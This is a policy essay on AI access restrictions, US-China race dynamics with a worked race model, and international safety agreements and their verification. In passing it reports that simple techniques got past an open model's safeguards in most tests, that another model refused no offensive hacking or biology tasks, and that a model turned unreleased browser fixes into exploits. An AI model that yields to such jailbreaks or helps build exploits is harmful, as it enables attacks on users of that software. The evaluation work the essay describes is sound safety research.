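European law could make the problem worse. As RUSI notes, the AI Act gives the AI Office published powers to demand information and evaluate models, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold. If the AI Office asked to evaluate a model that a new American order barred foreigners from using, the developer could not satisfy both governments and might have to stay out of the European market until one of them gave way.

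### Other bans, by companies and states

Companies had been turning customers away long before June. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company would lose access even if its staff and servers had never been in China. Anthropic said such companies might have to share data with Chinese intelligence services.

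China also restricts access to foreign models, which keeps out answers that its officials haven't checked. Its national firewall blocks ChatGPT and similar services, and the *Interim Measures* require regulators to act against foreign services that break Chinese rules. A student in Chengdu who wants to use ChatGPT is therefore blocked by her own government as well as by OpenAI, whose restriction denies China a capability.

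Bans on DeepSeek protect the governments that impose them. In early 2025 Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices and systems, and Taiwan and several American states imposed similar bans. These governments were mostly worried that DeepSeek's service sends users' data to China. That concern applies much more to the app and website than to the model's weights. An agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers sends nothing to DeepSeek, though it would still have to check the model for a backdoor or political bias.

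Governments can also use such bans against domestic companies. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label was meant to stop the American military from using Anthropic's models. Yet Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. This suggests that parts of the US government disagree about how risky Anthropic is as a supplier.

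### Four ways to choose users

These rules sort people by nationality, location, ownership or purpose. Each is easier to write down than to apply to millions of online accounts.

| Test | How a company can check | How people get round it | Who loses out unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Passports or other identity documents | Borrowed accounts, citizens acting for others | Foreign researchers and staff of allied firms |
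| Location | Internet address, payment details | Rerouted connections, resellers | Harmless users in a banned country |
| Ownership | Company registers, contracts | Front companies, stakes just below the limit | Subsidiaries with no link to a foreign state |
| Purpose | Stated use, filters, monitoring | False explanations, disguised requests | People doing legitimate security work |

Nationality was a particularly impractical basis for restricting a service as widely used as Fable 5. A company would have to collect identity documents from everyone, including its American customers, and protect a database that thieves would want. Large customers would have to do the same for their staff. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, software executive Mayur Upadhyaya notes that development teams and suppliers are inherently international. The magazine also says that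 Fable 5 returned with nationality checks, but Anthropic's detailed account of the new safeguards mentions none.

Even perfect nationality checks on users would do little to stop a spy agency, which can pay an American to open an account. Restricting access by nationality makes more sense for the few dozen people who can copy a model's weights, because a company can investigate each of them. The company would still lose some of its best researchers.

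Checking users' location is easy and keeps out casual users. It works poorly against determined companies, as the alleged distillation campaigns suggest. It also blocks a tourist in Shanghai but not a Chinese intelligence officer in London.

Rules based on ownership come closer to addressing the usual worry, that a foreign government could give a company orders. They work fairly well for large customers, since these sign contracts and file accounts. But a fixed ownership limit encourages evasion, because an investor with 49 percent of the shares can have almost as much influence as one with 51. Checking small companies thoroughly could cost more than they pay for the service.

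The purpose test is the only one of the four that depends on what the user does with the model. It applies equally to an American criminal and a foreign one, and a British hospital can pass it. But a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the person wants to repair the program or attack it. To deal with this, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless and keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, though both measures burden honest customers.

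The best combination of controls depends on how strong the model's own safeguards are. For a model with strong safeguards, such as Fable 5, the developer can rely mainly on filters and monitoring, with ownership checks on large accounts. A model with few safeguards, such as Mythos 5, needs closer control because the developer has to rely on the user's intentions. The developer can examine each organisation's owners, security and reasons for wanting access, since there are hundreds of applicants rather than millions. An allied government's cybersecurity agency could pass this examination as easily as an American bank, provided that approval isn't restricted to Americans.

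## Should a rival's rules change a country's own safety and security plans?

A rival's weak safety rules are a good reason for a country to guard its models better and fix its software sooner, but not to drop most of its own safety rules, because the rules now in force slow developers very little. The rival's conduct matters much more for a rule that would delay development for months, such as a long pause.

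### The argument from rivalry

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would hand the lead to a less careful country, which for Americans usually means China. This argument holds only if the rules slow the developers who obey them, the rival would not slow down too, and it matters who is ahead.

Some rules slow developers more than others. Publishing a risk plan, as California requires, takes some staff time, but most leading companies had written one before the law required it. Washington's voluntary review can last 30 days, but it delays a model's release rather than the research. The company can train its next model in the meantime, though it loses up to a month of revenue and user feedback. The strictest security measures would slow research far more.

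The premise that China would not slow down has some support. Beijing has rejected American calls to slow development and has not yet turned its warnings about frontier risks into requirements. But Chinese companies sometimes delay releases. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work.

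The wait doesn't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a test of the previous version, GLM-5.2, by the nonprofit SaferAI also suggests weak safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking and risky biology tasks.

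These tests show that one leading Chinese developer is careless about misuse, but not how Beijing would respond if the United States offered to bind its own developers in exchange. Washington has little to offer without a federal law on frontier models.

China's speed also depends on its chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent in China. An American rule that delayed developers by a few weeks would hardly change that ratio.

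The argument is now also made against the August framework, which asks for early access to closed American models but not open ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, who thinks this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The boost is probably small as long as the review is short and developers can decline it.

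The best evidence that a lead matters comes from hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that an openly available model with similar abilities appeared about five months later. In that time the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could keep such abilities from malicious people any longer. He was right about the trend, but the defenders still gained by starting early.

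A lead helps only if defenders use it well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find a flaw early therefore also have to get the fix to users before an attacker can turn it into an attack.

### How long is the lead?

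The gap between the best closed and open-weight models depends on what researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Several major open releases since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

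Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Open models are therefore improving about as fast as closed ones and show no clear sign of catching up overall.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

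These figures measure America's lead over China only indirectly. They cover publicly available models, and developers in both countries may have better unreleased ones. They are still a fair rough guide, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the leading closed models.

These estimates help show which rules could end the United States' lead. A six-month American pause would last twice as long as the overall gap, so Chinese developers who kept working could probably catch up or move ahead, although they would have no newer American models to distill during the pause. A rule that delayed research by a week would use up less than a tenth of the gap.

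### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have long worried that competitors who fear losing will take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically, with several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

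A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. At μ = 1, the largest possible advantage in skill helps a team as much as abandoning every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But if it wins, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, and since each team wins with probability 1/n, its expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss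 when the safety level s is μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

More enmity makes winning more valuable, so teams take more risks. Adding teams also increases risk-taking, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness.

The formulas for μ = 1 give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
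|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, safety is highest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has reason to cut its precautions to stay in front. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore makes the winner safer, which supports the premise that leads matter.

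The pattern has exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than precautions. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to skimp on precautions.

The same assumptions can show what happens when a law binds only one team, a case Armstrong and colleagues don't consider. Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Without the law, both choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With the law, one team must be completely safe, and the other knows this. If the other team chooses safety level s, it wins with probability 1 − s²/2. Its expected payoff, s times that probability, is highest when s is about 0.82.

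The rival now wins two races out of three, as the argument from rivalry predicts. But the chance of disaster falls to about 12 percent, because the rival can win while taking less risk. Even the team bound by the law is more likely to win safely, with its chance rising from 25 to 33 percent.

The calculation shows that one-sided rules can make sense even in a dangerous race, provided the rival believes the rules are real. It doesn't prove that they would work between the United States and China, because nobody can measure e or μ for the two countries, and real AI development has no single finish line.

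Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety can only lower a developer's chance of winning. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, replies that developers have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. For example, a coding agent that deletes customers' files would not help its developer win.

### Illustration: buying time with security

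A developer can extend its lead by working faster or by making its models harder to steal. Suppose a country's developers are L months ahead and a rival has a chance p of stealing their best model. If a theft wipes out the lead, the expected lead is (1 − p)L.

The table uses Raschka's figure of about three months and the midpoint of Barry's estimate for cybersecurity. The chances of theft are invented.

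| Lead | Chance of theft | Expected lead | Expected lead if security halves the chance | Extra lead needed to match this by speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 1.5 months | 2.25 months | 1.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 50% | 3.25 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| 3 months | 10% | 2.7 months | 2.85 months | 5 days |
| 6.5 months | 10% | 5.85 months | 6.2 months | 11 days |

If a country leads by L months and has a chance p of losing that lead to theft, reducing the chance by q adds qL months to its expected lead, while speeding up development by m months adds (1 − p)m. When theft is likely, improving security is the better choice, because half of any lead gained through speed is lost on average. When theft is unlikely, a few days of faster work add as much as improving security does.

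Security can also slow research, and the formula gives the longest acceptable delay. With a three-month lead, cutting the chance of theft from 50 to 25 percent is worthwhile if it delays the developer by less than a month. Cutting it from 10 to 5 percent is worthwhile only if the delay is less than about five days. Nobody knows the actual chance of theft, but the reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 suggest it is not small if a leading state makes a serious attempt.

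A bigger lead also doesn't guarantee more time for safety work. A company that gets a month further ahead by skipping tests has already given up some of that work. If it gains the month through better security, it can spend the time on testing without falling behind, though it may train a bigger model instead.

The formula leaves out a lot. A stolen copy becomes outdated, and the thief needs chips to run it, so a theft may erase less than the whole lead. The country that was robbed could also fall behind if the thief combines the stolen model with its own ideas. The measured gaps already reflect past distillation and any undiscovered theft, so applying p to them partly double-counts the loss.

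The formula also leaves out the harm a stolen model could do without its filters and the protection that good security gives against sabotage. Both omissions make security look less valuable than it is.

### Misreading a rival's motives

A government that misunderstands why a rival regulates AI is likely to misjudge what the rival will do next. China's draft export catalogue covers models above 10^26 operations, but it doesn't limit training and would license open releases automatically. American officials would be wrong to conclude from it that Beijing is holding back dangerous systems. Similarly, a ruling against replacing a worker with AI doesn't delay the next Chinese model.

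Officials who mistook such rules for a sign that China was holding back for safety would expect strong Chinese models later than they actually arrive, and might give hospitals and power companies too much time to fix their software. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. It reported in June that GLM-5.2 had startled people in Silicon Valley by matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work.

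The opposite mistake is to dismiss every Chinese warning about AI as propaganda. Officials who made it might ignore the planning agency's proposal for incident reporting, which could become a channel for warning other countries. They would also assume that no agreement was possible and plan to race. If Chinese officials noticed and planned to race too, each side would see the other's haste as proof that agreement was impossible.

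Chinese officials can misread Americans in similar ways. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. An official in Beijing could take the calls for a slowdown as sincere fear or as an attempt by the leading companies to preserve their lead, and the same executive could have both motives.

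Sacrifices are better evidence than statements of how seriously a government or company takes safety. Z.ai gave something up by delaying, so the delay deserves more weight than a speech about safety. The finished model's weak safeguards also matter, and together with the delay they suggest that Z.ai takes safety somewhat seriously but does not do it well.

Governments can also choose measures that help whether Beijing is sincere or cynical, such as guarding model weights and repairing software. By contrast, the value of a burdensome limit on training depends heavily on whether China would match it. The United States could offer to adopt such a limit if China adopted one that the United States could verify.

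Some people who study Chinese AI regulation think binding domestic rules would make Beijing's calls for cooperation more credible. American leaders have little reason to trust those calls while Chinese developers do less about catastrophic risks than their American competitors. A law requiring safety plans and tests for dangerous abilities would show more commitment than a speech, because Chinese companies would have to spend money and time complying. Regulators would also know how to enforce it, since they already make companies test chatbots against a list of 31 content risks.

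This argument is persuasive, and the calculation for a race in which one team is bound supports it. But Chinese officials hardly enforced their first rule on labelling AI-generated content, so a new statute alone would not convince a sceptical American. Sceptics would need to see Chinese regulators delay a model or penalise its developer. The United States has a similar credibility problem, because its framework is voluntary and secret.

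### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Two proposals from November 2026 could narrow some of the differences between countries' safety rules. The first, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the less sensitive results in a standard format, and to sharing information about serious incidents.

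Developers that signed the Paris Call also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required something similar. On this point the Call goes further than any American law, though companies can't be punished under it.

Accounts differ on who signed the Paris Declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but no Chinese company. Stanciuc adds that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

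The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration is too weak. The text supports this criticism, since developers need only support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration sets no common limit on risk. A company that already tests its models could sign without changing much.

The standard format may still be useful. If a laboratory in Tokyo and another in London report the same tests in the same way, a smaller country can compare models without testing them itself. The declaration would do much less to prevent foreign theft, because it contains no specific promise to protect model weights from other states.

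On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states to develop a broader framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that countries also need common methods to verify risks.

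One advantage of the UN is that the United States and China are both members, but its members want different things from AI governance. At the summit in Barbados where Guterres made the proposal, participants also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. These pools would be hard to reconcile with American export controls if China could use them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

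A narrower agreement between the United States and China may be easier to reach. GCSP reports that Bessent said in May the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It points out that states usually begin with limited, practical measures, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the 2027 meeting of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

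### What verification would need

An agreement to limit or test frontier models would need to define clearly which models it covers. GCSP describes a proposal to define them by a compute range of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, combined with abilities well beyond those of earlier models. The parties would also have to agree on the tests, who runs them, and what happens to a country that breaks the rules.

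Released open-weight models are the easiest to check because anyone can download and test them. CAISI and AISI have both tested GLM-5.2. Chinese officials can't examine the weights of closed American models, and American companies restrict Chinese customers' access even to the models' outputs. A balanced agreement would therefore require a greater increase in openness from American companies than from Chinese ones, and American companies also have the most to lose from theft.

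Unreleased models are much harder to check. Inspectors would have to count chips and also see records of large training runs, which could reveal how a company builds its models. Inspectors from a country both sides trust could examine the records and test the model on the developer's protected machines, then report only whether the model met the agreed standard.

*Racing to the Precipice* also gives a reason to report only a pass or fail. In its model of an AI race, teams usually take more risks when they learn how capable their rivals are, so inspectors should confirm that a developer took the promised precautions while revealing as little as possible about its system's abilities. This is difficult when the test measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking, because a rival can infer from a failure that the system is strong.

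Inspectors would also miss things, so an agreement needs other sources of information. The Paris Call commits governments that sign it to offering confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without retaliation. The channels would be most useful in the American and Chinese companies that outsiders find hardest to inspect, but neither the United States nor China has signed the call. They would also need a rule on disclosing secrets, because an engineer who reports a hidden training run to a foreign inspector might otherwise be prosecuted as a spy.
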